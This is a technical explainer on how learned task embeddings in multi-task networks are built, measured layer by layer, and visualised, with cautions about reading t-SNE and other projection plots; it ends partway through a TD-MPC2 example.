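# Testing what learned task embeddings in multi-task networks encode

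## Task embeddings and what it means to say they encode something

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. A task can be almost any prediction or control problem, such as labelling the words of a sentence with their parts of speech, forecasting the output of a particular solar park, or making a simulated robot walk. Many multi-task networks receive, along with each input, a vector that specifies which task to perform. The network learns this vector, called a task embedding, during training. Researchers often report that related tasks end up with similar embeddings, and their evidence is often a plot in which the embeddings form clusters. How much can be concluded from such a plot depends on how the embeddings were produced and on what it means for them to encode something about the tasks.

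### One network, many tasks

Grape growers need to know the temperature at which dormant buds freeze. It shifts with the weather and differs between cultivars, and measurements are scarce: Saxena, Pesántez-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series*, had 34 seasons of data for Riesling and four for Cabernet Franc. They treated each of 21 cultivars as a task and trained one network on all of them. Such a network minimises a joint loss, which in its simplest form is a plain sum:

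total loss = Σ_m Σ_(x,y) L_m( f(x, m), y )

The outer sum runs over the tasks m, and the inner sum runs over the training examples of task m. The input x is a run of daily weather, y is the correct answer, f(x, m) is the network's prediction for task m, and L_m is a number that grows with the error. The average error across the cultivars was 2.69 degrees Celsius for separate networks and 1.64 for the joint one.

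The function f(x, m) needs m because two cultivars in the same vineyard have the same weather but freeze at different temperatures. A network that receives only the weather must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. One remedy is to give each task its own output layer, or head, on top of the shared layers. Another is to make the task an input. The simplest such input is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one at the position of the wanted task. Any two one-hot codes are √2 apart, so the codes don't reflect that some tasks have more in common than others. A task embedding is a denser and usually shorter list of numbers whose values training can adjust.

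On the grape data, separate heads and task embeddings tied at 1.64 degrees. In robot control, however, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that embeddings outperformed separate heads at every network size they tried, with fewer parameters. A more recent humanoid-control agent, in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), has no separate heads, and all its major components take a learned task embedding as input.

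### The embedding table

The mechanism is a lookup. Let W be a table with one row per task, and call row m w_m. This row is the embedding of task m. Multiplying the one-hot code δ_m by the table picks out the row, because every other row meets a zero:

g(m) = δ_m W = w_m

Suppose the embedding table for three tasks has the rows (0.2, −1.1), (0.3, −0.9) and (−1.5, 0.4). Multiplying the one-hot code (0, 1, 0) by this table gives the second row, (0.3, −0.9). Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, wrote this product as an equation for categories of any kind, such as shops or days of the week, and concluded that an embedding layer is a linear layer with a one-hot input. The vectors are that layer's weights, and training adjusts them like any other weights. Schreiber, Vogt and Sick (2022), in *Task Embedding Temporal Convolution Networks for Transfer Learning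 Problems*, applied the equation to tasks.

When the network processes an example of another task, row w_m is multiplied by zero, so only examples of task m update it. No term of the joint loss contains two rows of the table. The rows are coupled through the rest of the network, because they all feed into the same shared weights, which are updated by examples of every task.

Researchers also use "task embedding" for vectors they compute after training. *TASK2VEC*, by Achille, Lam and colleagues, retrains only the classifier of a fixed, pretrained image network on a task, then estimates the Fisher information for each filter, which measures how much the network's predictions depend on that filter. Such a vector is a measurement of the task, whereas a learned embedding is part of the network that performs the task.

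### How the vector enters the network

The simplest route is concatenation, which joins the task embedding to the input end to end. The next layer multiplies the joined vector by a weight matrix, and that matrix splits into a block A for the input and a block B for the embedding:

h = φ( A x + B w_m + b )

Here b is a bias, φ a nonlinear function and h the layer's output. For a given task, the transformed embedding B w_m is the same for every input x, so concatenation amounts to giving each task its own bias in the layer that receives the embedding. The embedding can also be concatenated deeper in the network. For example, one network for labelling words appends a 25-number task embedding to each word's 600-number encoding.

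Addition places the vector at the output of a layer:

h′ = h + B w_m

Schreiber and colleagues use this form in a network that forecasts wind and solar power, where each channel of a convolutional layer receives its own constant at all time steps. In preliminary experiments they tried concatenation, which repeated the same numbers at every time step, and the training error plateaued. The matrix B is optional. *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) describes a two-task model of exam-question difficulty that adds the task's row directly to the vector of a single token before the first layer, with both rows starting at zero.

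In a third design the embedding scales activations as well as shifting them. This is common with adapters, small trainable layers that engineers insert into a large pretrained network while they hold its own weights fixed. Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, who trained one language model on 101 tasks, use a formula from earlier work by Pilault and colleagues:

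h′ = h + (S w_m) ⊙ h + B w_m

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and S is a second learned matrix. The right-hand side equals (1 + S w_m) ⊙ h + B w_m, so the embedding sets a scale and an offset for every activation. An embedding of 32 numbers per task was enough for this. The adapters also use these 32 numbers to compute the scale and offset of their layer normalisation, a step that standardises activations.

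Saxena and colleagues compared concatenation with entry-by-entry addition and multiplication on the 21 cultivars, and concatenation had the lowest average error. That was only one dataset, and the wind and solar case gave the opposite result. The choice also affects how the vectors can be studied. With concatenation or addition, a task shifts the receiving layer by a fixed amount, so researchers can compare these shifts between tasks without running any data through the network. With multiplication, the effect depends on h and therefore on the input, so two tasks may differ a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others.

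### Why similar tasks might get similar vectors

The expectation that similar tasks will have similar embeddings comes from word embeddings, in which "king" and "queen" end up close together. Schreiber and Sick (2020), in *Emerging Relation Network and Task Embedding for Multi-Task Regression Problems*, applied it to power forecasting, where they considered two wind parks similar if they turn wind speed into power in a similar way. In the later paper, Schreiber and colleagues justify the expectation by noting that if similar tasks have similar vectors, the later layers can apply a similar transformation to both.

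The argument rests on continuity. A small change in w_m produces a small change in the output, unless the shared layers are very steep. Two tasks that need nearly the same answers can therefore have nearby embeddings without hurting performance, and what the shared weights learn from one task helps with the other. Tasks that need opposite answers must have embeddings that are farther apart, unless the network responds sharply to a tiny difference.

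This argument gives good reason to think that tasks with nearly identical vectors behave alike, but much less reason to think that tasks which behave alike must have nearly identical vectors. If B(w_p − w_q) = 0, for instance, tasks p and q have the same transformed embedding however far apart their rows are, and the network treats the two tasks identically if the vectors enter it nowhere else. Nothing in the joint loss would then pull the rows together, since none of its terms contains both. In a typical case, Sileo and Moens minimise only the sum of the tasks' classification losses.

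Designers who want task embeddings arranged in a particular way have to add something to produce that arrangement. *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026) adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each training example towards the embedding of its own task and away from the other embeddings. The stated purpose is to make the embeddings capture what is intrinsic to the tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) has the opposite aim. It treats task embeddings as orthogonal, or suggests a regularisation term to make them so, because this makes it easier for a routing component that sends inputs to specialised sub-networks to distinguish the tasks. Orthogonal vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so a network built that way can perform its tasks well while its embeddings contain no information about which tasks are similar.

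Embeddings can also be close for reasons other than task similarity. Schreiber and colleagues tried a Bayesian variant of the embedding layer, which puts the same prior on every row, and they note that the prior keeps tasks close together when there is too little data to distinguish them. Two parks may therefore be neighbours because neither has been measured for long. Similarly, if two rows start at zero, a short distance between them may only mean that training moved neither very far.

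Task embeddings can develop structure without a dedicated loss term. Nauman and colleagues trained theirs only by backpropagating the loss from the control tasks. When they plotted the embeddings of 80 tasks with several robot bodies along the two directions of greatest variation, tasks with similar bodies clustered together.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Changpinyo, Hu and Sha (2018) made an early plot of this kind in *Multi-Task Learning for Sequence Tagging*. They trained one network on 11 language tasks that each attach a label to every word of a sentence, including two part-of-speech schemes, named-entity recognition and sentence compression. They projected the 25-dimensional task embeddings onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together. Syntactic tasks formed one cluster and semantic tasks another. Chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases, fell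 in between, and Changpinyo et al. suggested that this might explain why training on it never harmed any other task.

In the plot, the two part-of-speech schemes, which used the same sentences, were neighbours, but two semantic tasks that also shared their sentences were not, so the tasks were not grouped by dataset alone. The paper cautions that the vectors "are not guaranteed to be interpretable" and leaves a thorough investigation of the information in them to future work. A footnote adds that the embeddings differed from run to run when the task was given to the encoder as an extra token in front of the sentence.

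The weakest reading of the claim that these vectors encode whether a task is syntactic is that the property can be read off the vector. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how several fields use the word "representation" and distinguishes internal states that merely carry information from states whose information is usable and from states that the system actually uses. Task embeddings trivially carry information, because each task has its own row and a decoder that memorises the rows can return any fact about any task. The usual test is therefore a probe, a simple classifier, often linear, that predicts the property from the vector. With few tasks, even this test is too easy to pass. Barring special coincidences, a flat boundary can divide eleven points in 25 dimensions into any two groups, so a linear probe could separate the syntactic tasks perfectly even if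 the vectors were random. Only the probe's score on tasks it has not seen is evidence that the vectors encode the property. A failed probe is weak evidence that they don't, as Baker and colleagues point out, because the information may be present in another format.

On another reading the claim concerns distances: tasks that are alike lie near each other, and unlike tasks lie far apart. A successful probe does not establish this. Imagine vectors in which one small coordinate marks syntax and twenty large ones vary with the size of the training set. A linear probe could find the small coordinate, while the nearest neighbours of a syntactic task would be tasks with similar amounts of data. The test here is a comparison between two sets of distances, one from the vectors and one from some independent measure of how the tasks relate. Guo and Berkhahn proposed such a measure for categories in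 general:

d(p, q) = average over x of | f(x, p) − f(x, q) |

"Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables" defines the distance between two categories as the mean difference in output when one is swapped for the other and all other inputs stay the same. For 10,000 random pairs among 1,115 German drugstores, the paper plots this distance against the distance between the learned vectors. The relation is roughly linear, with a clear upper and lower boundary, but far from exact. The paper also checks numerically that no arrangement of points in ordinary Euclidean space reproduces these output-based distances, so an exact match was impossible.

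The strongest reading of "encode" is that the network uses the information. Neither probes nor distances can settle whether it does. Baker and colleagues class both linear decoding and representational similarity analysis, the standard technique for comparing sets of distances, as evidence of potential use only. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the model's behaviour. They propose intervening to remove or change the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports Harding's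 criterion that a system represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform its task, and objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about what a system represents less general.

There is often no doubt that a network uses the task embedding as a whole. In the word-labelling network, the same sentence needs different labels under the two part-of-speech schemes, and the shared decoder can determine which scheme applies only from the task embedding. (This is less certain in Sileo and Moens's network, where each task also keeps its own classifier.) So if replacing one task's vector with another's changes the output, that confirms only that the vector selects the task. It doesn't show whether the property that a probe found, or the closeness that a plot displayed, plays any part in the selection. Testing that requires changing the property while leaving the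 rest of the vector alone, and predicting beforehand how the output should change.

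## Getting one vector per task at each layer

A task has a single row in the embedding table, but at a hidden layer it produces a different activation for every input. Let h(x, t) be a layer's activation when the network processes input x under task t. Comparing tasks at that layer requires combining each task's activations into one layer task vector. Researchers usually average h(x, t) over a set of inputs. The alternative is to concatenate the activations, so that 100 inputs and a layer of 64 units give a vector of 6,400 numbers. The two methods can lead to completely different conclusions about which tasks are similar.

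Either way, every task should receive the same inputs in the same order. This is easy in a network with task embeddings, because one can hold x fixed and swap the embedding row, and no labels are needed. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) does this with networks that receive coloured shapes together with cues for what to attend to and how to respond. It presents the same set of shapes under two tasks that differ in one cue, records the activations of every hidden layer, averages 30 repeats of each presentation to reduce noise, and then averages over shapes for each task and layer.

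### What averaging discards

With matched inputs, any activation splits into four parts:

h(x, t) = m + a(t) + b(x) + c(x, t)

The grand mean m is the average response over all inputs and tasks. The task effect a(t) is the average response under task t minus m, and the input effect b(x) is the average response to input x minus m. The interaction c(x, t) is what remains of the response after subtracting m, a(t) and b(x). Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, split recordings from animal brains this way and note that factorial analysis of variance uses the same split. If every combination of input and task occurs equally often, the parts are uncorrelated.

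When we subtract one task from another, m and b(x) cancel. The distance between averaged vectors is then the length of a(p) − a(q). For joined vectors over n inputs, the squared distance is

Σ_x | h(x, p) − h(x, q) |² = n | a(p) − a(q) |² + Σ_x | c(x, p) − c(x, q) |²

so joining keeps the interaction and averaging throws it away.

If a unit responds to two inputs with +1 and −1 under task A, and with −1 and +1 under task B, both task means are 0, so the distance between the averaged vectors is also 0. The joined vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 apart. The grand mean, the task effects and the input effects are all zero here, so the response consists entirely of the interaction between task and input. This can arise in practice because a unit near the output may have to reverse its response if two tasks require opposite answers.

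The task and the input may not interact at the layer that receives the embedding. A concatenated or added embedding shifts that layer by the same amount for every input, so the interaction appears only at the next nonlinearity. For example, suppose a unit replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the task adds 1 to the sum, an input whose sum was 2 now gives 3, but one whose sum was −3 still gives 0. An embedding that scales activations creates an interaction at the layer that receives it.

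A large interaction between task and input may only reflect the output the model is about to produce. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) splits the hidden states of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, into components for the task, the current token and their interaction. The interaction grew in the last layers, but the scores the model was about to output for each possible next token accounted for essentially all of it. Task identity was cleanest in the middle layers. A shared multi-task network probably behaves similarly, because the activations just before the output must resemble the answers, which depend on both task and input. It therefore seems better to report the task effect and the interaction separately than to rely on one kind of layer task vector.

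Some researchers work unit by unit instead. A measure that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019 compares how much a unit's response varies under each of two tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies it to two cognitive tasks. In networks with softplus activation, 74% of units specialised in one of the tasks. In networks with tanh activation, the measure showed no such division, yet the tasks did separate along directions that combine many units. The measure would also miss the unit in the example above, because its response varies equally under both tasks. Euclidean distances between whole activation vectors don't have this weakness, because rotating the axes doesn't change them.

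### When each task runs on its own data

It is tempting to run every task on its own test set, where the data already sit. The average for task t over its own inputs D_t is then

m + a(t) + average over D_t of [ b(x) + c(x, t) ]

and the input effect no longer cancels. Suppose a unit simply reports wind speed and ignores the task. If the wind averages 9 metres per second at a coastal park and 5 at an inland one, the two task means differ by 4, although the network treats the parks identically. A plot of such vectors would group the parks by climate. That grouping looks so plausible that nobody might question it.

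Partial overlap between the data sets can also give misleading results. Kobak and colleagues construct a toy example with two factors of two values each, in which neither the factors nor the noise produce any correlation between two measured variables. The correlation is zero when every combination of values has 10 data points, but 0.8 when two combinations have 10 and the other two have 100. They correct this by averaging within each combination, then weighting all combinations equally, which requires some data in each.

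The number of inputs averaged also affects how similar two task vectors look. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models an activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise. Averaging over n activations keeps μ and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so averages over more activations lie closer to μ and have a higher cosine similarity with each other. If the noise in a single activation is typically as long as μ, two averages over 34 inputs have a cosine of about 0.97, and two averages over four inputs about 0.80. The grape cultivars differed this much in how many seasons of data they had, so the vectors for cultivars with many seasons could look alike just because they averaged more inputs.

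The obvious solution is to use a common pool with the same number of inputs from every task. However, the network will then run each task on some inputs that were not in that task's training data, and its activations on those inputs may mean little. One can repeat the analysis using each task's data in turn as the pool and see whether the similarity structure changes. Sometimes no common pool exists, as with robots that have different sensors, and differences between tasks then can't be separated from differences between inputs.

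### Centring, scaling and a reversed result

The grand mean can be far larger than the differences between tasks. For example, if three tasks have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0), the first two have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), from all three changes that cosine similarity to −1. The Euclidean distance between the first two stays 2, because subtracting the same vector from every task doesn't change the differences between them. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring the cluster centres of activations lowered their mean pairwise cosine from 0.362 to 0.002 in a language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model.

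Centred cosines need careful interpretation when there are few tasks, because the centred vectors must sum to zero. The cosine between two tasks is always −1, and with N equidistant tasks every pair has a cosine of −1/(N − 1). Centring also doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses correlations to judge a language model's vectors for 169 demographic groups. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 by putting different types of group on a common scale, but it lowered the correlation within types, which was the one of interest.

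Several studies had reported that networks with random weights match human primary visual cortex (V1) as well as trained networks do, or better. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (November 2026), Leutenegger re-examined one such result of their own. The method computes how dissimilar the brain's responses to each pair of images are, does the same for a network, and correlates the two sets of numbers. In the first data set, the untrained network's correlation was higher by 0.030, but subtracting a response profile common to all images from the brain scans reduced that lead to 0.005. In a second data set of eight people, the trained network led by 0.012 under the standard normalisation. When the responses were left raw, the untrained network led by 0.116, and it was ahead in all eight people.

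The distance between two response patterns was one minus their correlation. Correlation subtracts each pattern's own average over units but, unlike centring, does not remove a profile that all patterns share. Two images then count as similar if both evoke a strong response, so the matrices mostly reflect response strength, the untrained network's more than the trained one's. When Leutenegger removed this component from both sides in the second data set, the lead of 0.116 became −0.009.

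The sizes of these effects don't carry over to task vectors, because the data were brain scans and the correlations in the first data set were tiny, at most about 0.05. The mechanism does carry over, since the grand mean m is exactly such a shared profile. It could distort an untrained control, which is the same measurement on a network with random weights. Euclidean distance avoids this problem, but in the first data set it still put the untrained network ahead by 0.023, for reasons Leutenegger could not explain. Of the 28 distinct combinations of normalisation and distance tried on that data set, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 were undecided. It is therefore worth trying at least a second combination before reporting a result for task vectors.

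Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages a language model's hidden states for each word type. In GPT-2, the mean of these averages grows in length from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance of a word type from that mean grows from about 28 in the early layers to about 114 at the last, but shrinks from about 0.8 to 0.3 times the mean's length. Dividing all distances at a layer by their average removes the overall growth without changing the similarity structure. Dividing each unit by its own standard deviation does change the structure. It stops a few large units from dominating, but gives units that barely vary as much weight as the others.

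### Residual connections

GPT-2 and most other deep networks have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing it:

h_next = h + F(h)

The task effect after the block is therefore the task effect before it plus the task effect in F(h). If a network adds the task embedding to its first hidden state, the embedding is still part of the sum ten blocks later unless some block cancels it. Related tasks can therefore remain close in late layers just because the original embedding is still there. Recording F(h) as well as the running sum helps, because F(h) contains only what the block computed. But a block may copy its input into F(h), so this doesn't test whether the network uses the embedding.

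### Noise from too few inputs

Most trained networks give the same activation for the same input every time, so noise in layer task vectors comes mainly from the choice of inputs. In the example with the reversing unit, the true task means are equal. But a random draw of ten inputs, half of each kind on average, will often be uneven, and the measured means will differ. The expected squared distance between them is 4/10 = 0.4 instead of 0. Squaring makes errors in either direction add to the distance, so the bias is always upward.

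As Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the bias is worse when it is uneven. Conditions with noisier measurements look farther apart, and the distance matrix acquires a structure that has nothing to do with the underlying representations. Cross-validated distances avoid this. One splits the inputs into two independent halves, computes the task effects a₁ and a₂ separately in each, and multiplies the differences:

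d(p, q) = ( a₁(p) − a₁(q) ) · ( a₂(p) − a₂(q) )

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and d is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. If the true distance is 0, the estimates scatter around 0, and about half of them are negative. Schütt and colleagues average over all pairs of partitions and weight the units by the inverse of their noise covariance. Joined responses from a noise-free network do not need this correction. Their squared distance divided by n is already an unbiased estimate of the average squared difference over all inputs, though imprecise if n is small.

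### Input-by-input matrices

The procedures above lead directly to a task-by-task matrix with one distance for each pair of tasks. Representational similarity analysis, which came from neuroscience, first builds an input-by-input matrix for each task, showing how differently the network responds to each pair of inputs. It then compares these matrices between tasks to fill a task-by-task matrix.

Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, applied this method to computer-vision tasks. Their 20 networks, one per task, were trained separately, so they had no common set of units in which to subtract activations. Dwivedi and Roig showed every network the same 500 images and computed one minus the Pearson correlation between its responses to each pair of images. They then compared each pair of networks by the rank correlation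 between their matrices. The resulting 20 × 20 matrix grouped the tasks into two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic ones. It correlated at 0.62 with a matrix derived from how well each network transferred to the other tasks. With 400 or more images, the similarity rankings correlated above 0.99 with those from 2,000 images.

All tasks looked very similar at the networks' first block and less similar at deeper blocks. The high early similarity may partly come from similarity among the input images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that images with similar pixels get similar responses in early layers, even in random networks, which makes unrelated networks look alike. After a correction for this input similarity, two random networks had a much lower similarity score than a pretrained network paired with its fine-tuned version.

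*Controllable Dynamic Multi-Task Architectures* (Raychaudhuri, Suh and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of this method to decide which tasks should share layers. For each task and layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of K inputs, which gives a K × K matrix. The distance between two tasks at a layer is the square root of the summed squared differences between their matrices. The paper then rescales each row of the task-by-task distance matrix to run from 0 to 1, subtracts it from 1, and averages over layers. The result is reasonable for choosing which tasks should share layers, but it can't show how similarity changes through a network, because the average merges the layers and the rescaling hides whether all tasks are close or all are far apart.

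In a shared network, input-by-input matrices can miss differences between tasks. The reversing unit separates its two inputs by 2 under both task A and task B, so the two matrices are identical. Matrices of Euclidean distances also don't change under a constant shift between tasks, which is what an added task embedding contributes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries among the inputs also allow functionally equivalent networks to have different matrices. Some popular scores for comparing matrices are too high when there are few inputs, because they include each input's comparison with itself. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) offers an estimator without this bias.

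The method suits questions about how a task organises its inputs. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) used different learning algorithms to train two networks to navigate the same maze. One network developed similar activations for positions that play equivalent roles in the maze, and the other for positions that call for the same move. Direct task-by-task distances are the better starting point for finding which tasks a shared network processes similarly.

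### Where to measure

The measurements are taken at each layer that the task information passes through. The set of inputs, the centring and the distance measure should be the same at every layer. Otherwise, a change in the similarity structure from one layer to the next may come from the method.

1. **Task embedding.** Take the rows of the embedding table as they are. This needs no inputs.
2. **Transformed embedding.** Compute B w_t at every place where the embedding enters the network. If the embedding also scales activations, compute S w_t too. This needs no inputs either.
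3. **Each hidden layer, in order.** Run the matched inputs under every task and record the activations after the nonlinearity. Compute both averaged and joined vectors. In a residual network, record each block's own output beside the running sum, and in a network that reads sequences, fix the position or time step.
4. **Output.** Join the outputs for all inputs. Guo and Berkhahn's distance, the mean change in output when one category replaces another, belongs here. If tasks have separate heads with different kinds of answer, the last shared layer is the final point at which a comparison makes sense.

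## Plotting the tasks and reading the plot

Researchers can't plot a vector of 25 or 96 numbers directly, so they project task embeddings onto a plane. Every projection discards some information, and the common methods differ in what they discard, so they can produce quite different plots of the same embedding table.

### What each projection keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the tasks vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and plots the tasks along these two. Tasks that are far apart can overlap in the plot, but no two tasks appear farther apart than they are. The share of the total variance that falls along the two axes shows how much the plot leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives shares of 49% for a set of mouse brain cells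 and 5.8% for human genomes. With few tasks, the share is high even for meaningless vectors. Eleven random points in 25 dimensions, the size of Changpinyo and colleagues' table, have about 40% of their variance along the first two axes.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from the distances d_ij between tasks i and j. Its metric form looks for positions y in the plane that make this sum small:

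Σ_(i<j) ( d_ij − | y_i − y_j | )²

Metric MDS is designed to preserve large and small distances alike. This is impossible in two dimensions when more than three tasks are all nearly the same distance apart, because a plane can hold at most three equidistant points. On the genomes, MDS produced a round disc in which the populations were hardly separated. Classical MDS, a simpler form, gives the same picture as PCA if the distances are Euclidean.

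Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close rather than to preserve most distances. De Bodt and colleagues compared methods on four data sets and found that t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and MDS best preserved the overall pattern of distances.

### How t-SNE places the points

For each task i, t-SNE turns the distances to the other tasks into probabilities:

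p(j|i) = exp( −d_ij² / 2σ_i² ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp( −d_ik² / 2σ_i² )

The width σ_i determines how fast the probability falls with distance. The algorithm sets σ_i separately for each task so that every task has the same perplexity, which the user chooses. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of a task's probabilities. It equals k when a task's probability is spread evenly over k others, so it works as an effective number of neighbours. With n tasks, the algorithm then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into p_ij = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / (2n).

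The positions in the plane have probabilities too, but these follow a heavy-tailed curve:

q_ij = ( 1 + | y_i − y_j |² )⁻¹ / Σ_(k≠l) ( 1 + | y_k − y_l |² )⁻¹

A plane has less room than a space of many dimensions. Because this curve falls slowly, moderately distant tasks can sit far apart in the plane instead of crowding together. Finally, t-SNE moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

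KL = Σ_(i≠j) p_ij log( p_ij / q_ij )

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so minimising it tends to keep neighbours together. A pair with p close to zero adds almost nothing, however far apart the two points are. The gap between two clusters is therefore a poor measure of how different they are. This weakens Changpinyo and colleagues' reading of their t-SNE plot, where chunking fell between the syntactic and semantic tasks. Intermediate cases may also not appear between clusters. For example, de Bodt and colleagues warn that t-SNE and UMAP may place a person of mixed ancestry inside one cluster.

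UMAP also starts from each point's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and balances attraction between neighbours against repulsion between all points. Its stronger attraction makes its clusters tighter. Both methods can produce different arrangements from different starting positions.

### Few points, and more than one plot

Most users of t-SNE have thousands of points, but a multi-task network often has 10 to 100 tasks. A perplexity of 30 is a common choice for large data sets. With 36 tasks, each task has only 35 possible neighbours, so this setting makes almost every task a neighbour of every other.

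If the 36 tasks form three groups of 12, with one distance within groups and a larger one between them, t-SNE must widen σ_i to reach a perplexity of 30. Each task in the same group then gets a probability of about 5.3%, and each task in another group gets about 1.7%. That ratio is about three to one however far apart the groups are. At a perplexity of 15, it is about 29 to one. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours causes a similar problem because it includes nearly half of the other tasks.

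Comparing a t-SNE plot of the task embeddings with one of a later layer can't show whether the tasks have moved closer together. t-SNE adapts σ_i to the density of each neighbourhood, so the plots don't preserve cluster sizes or overall scale. If a layer shrinks every distance between tasks to a hundredth, each σ_i shrinks by the same factor and t-SNE produces the same plot. The axes of a t-SNE plot also have no meaning, and a rotated or mirrored plot is equally good. PCA keeps the scale, but it computes new axes for every layer.

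### Clear clusters from almost equal distances

*Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) supports t-SNE with a proof about its first phase, early exaggeration, which multiplies every p_ij by a factor α. The proof assumes that any two points in the same cluster have a p_ij above a set minimum, that the starting positions lie in a small square, and that α times the step size is within certain bounds. Under these assumptions, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball in the plane. Two clusters could land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

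The convergence breaks down if α times the step size exceeds roughly the number of points. The standard values at the time were 12 and 200, which multiply to 2,400, so the theorem doesn't cover a plot of 36 or 80 tasks made with those settings. A larger limitation is that the theorem shows that clustered data give a clustered plot, but someone looking at a plot needs to know whether a clustered plot implies clustered data.

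Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a strongly clustered t-SNE plot can come from weakly clustered data. They measured clustering with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the data set's score is the average over all points. They proved that for any clustered data set there is another that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score smaller by any chosen factor. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score barely above 0.

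This happens because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Take four tasks in two pairs, with distance 1 within pairs and 2 between them, so the silhouette score is 0.5. Now add one coordinate per task, equal to √50 for that task and 0 for the others. Every squared distance grows by 100, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to about 0.015, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

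An embedding table can come close to this by accident. If the rows start as long random vectors and training adds only a small shared component, the random parts are nearly at right angles and add almost the same amount to every squared distance. The plot may then show the small component as distinct clusters. Bergam and colleagues note that this property can help filter out high-dimensional noise, so the clusters may well be real, but the plot doesn't show how weak they are. The ranking of the distances is also unchanged, so the weakness is visible only in how much the distances differ.

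Nearly equal distances also make the plot unstable. A second theorem shows that any two t-SNE plots with the same number of points can come from data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots. The changes were designed to produce each plot, and random noise might not produce such neat ones. But random vectors in many dimensions are close to equidistant, as are the orthogonal task embeddings that *One Model for All Tasks* recommends, so plots of either deserve particular suspicion.

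t-SNE understates how far outliers are from the other points. The probabilities p(j|i) sum to one for every task i, even one that is far from all the others, so some attraction always pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues proved that with many points, the gap between one point and the rest in a t-SNE plot can't be wider than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together.

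t-SNE can also hide real clusters. The same paper sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. Adding one point at the mean of the data destroyed the separation, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most others. A task with very little data might have the same effect in an embedding table if a prior or zero initialization keeps its row near the centre. UMAP was less affected by such a point, but it also produced nearly the same clusters for weakly clustered data and often placed outliers deep inside clusters.

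### Eighty control tasks and one outlier

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained an agent on 80 simulated control tasks and plotted its task embeddings with t-SNE. The agent plans with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Fifty tasks come from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and 30 from DMControl, which has many different bodies. "Door Open" and "Door Close" were close together in the plot, and in general the embeddings reflected the body and the objects more than the goal, such as walking or running.

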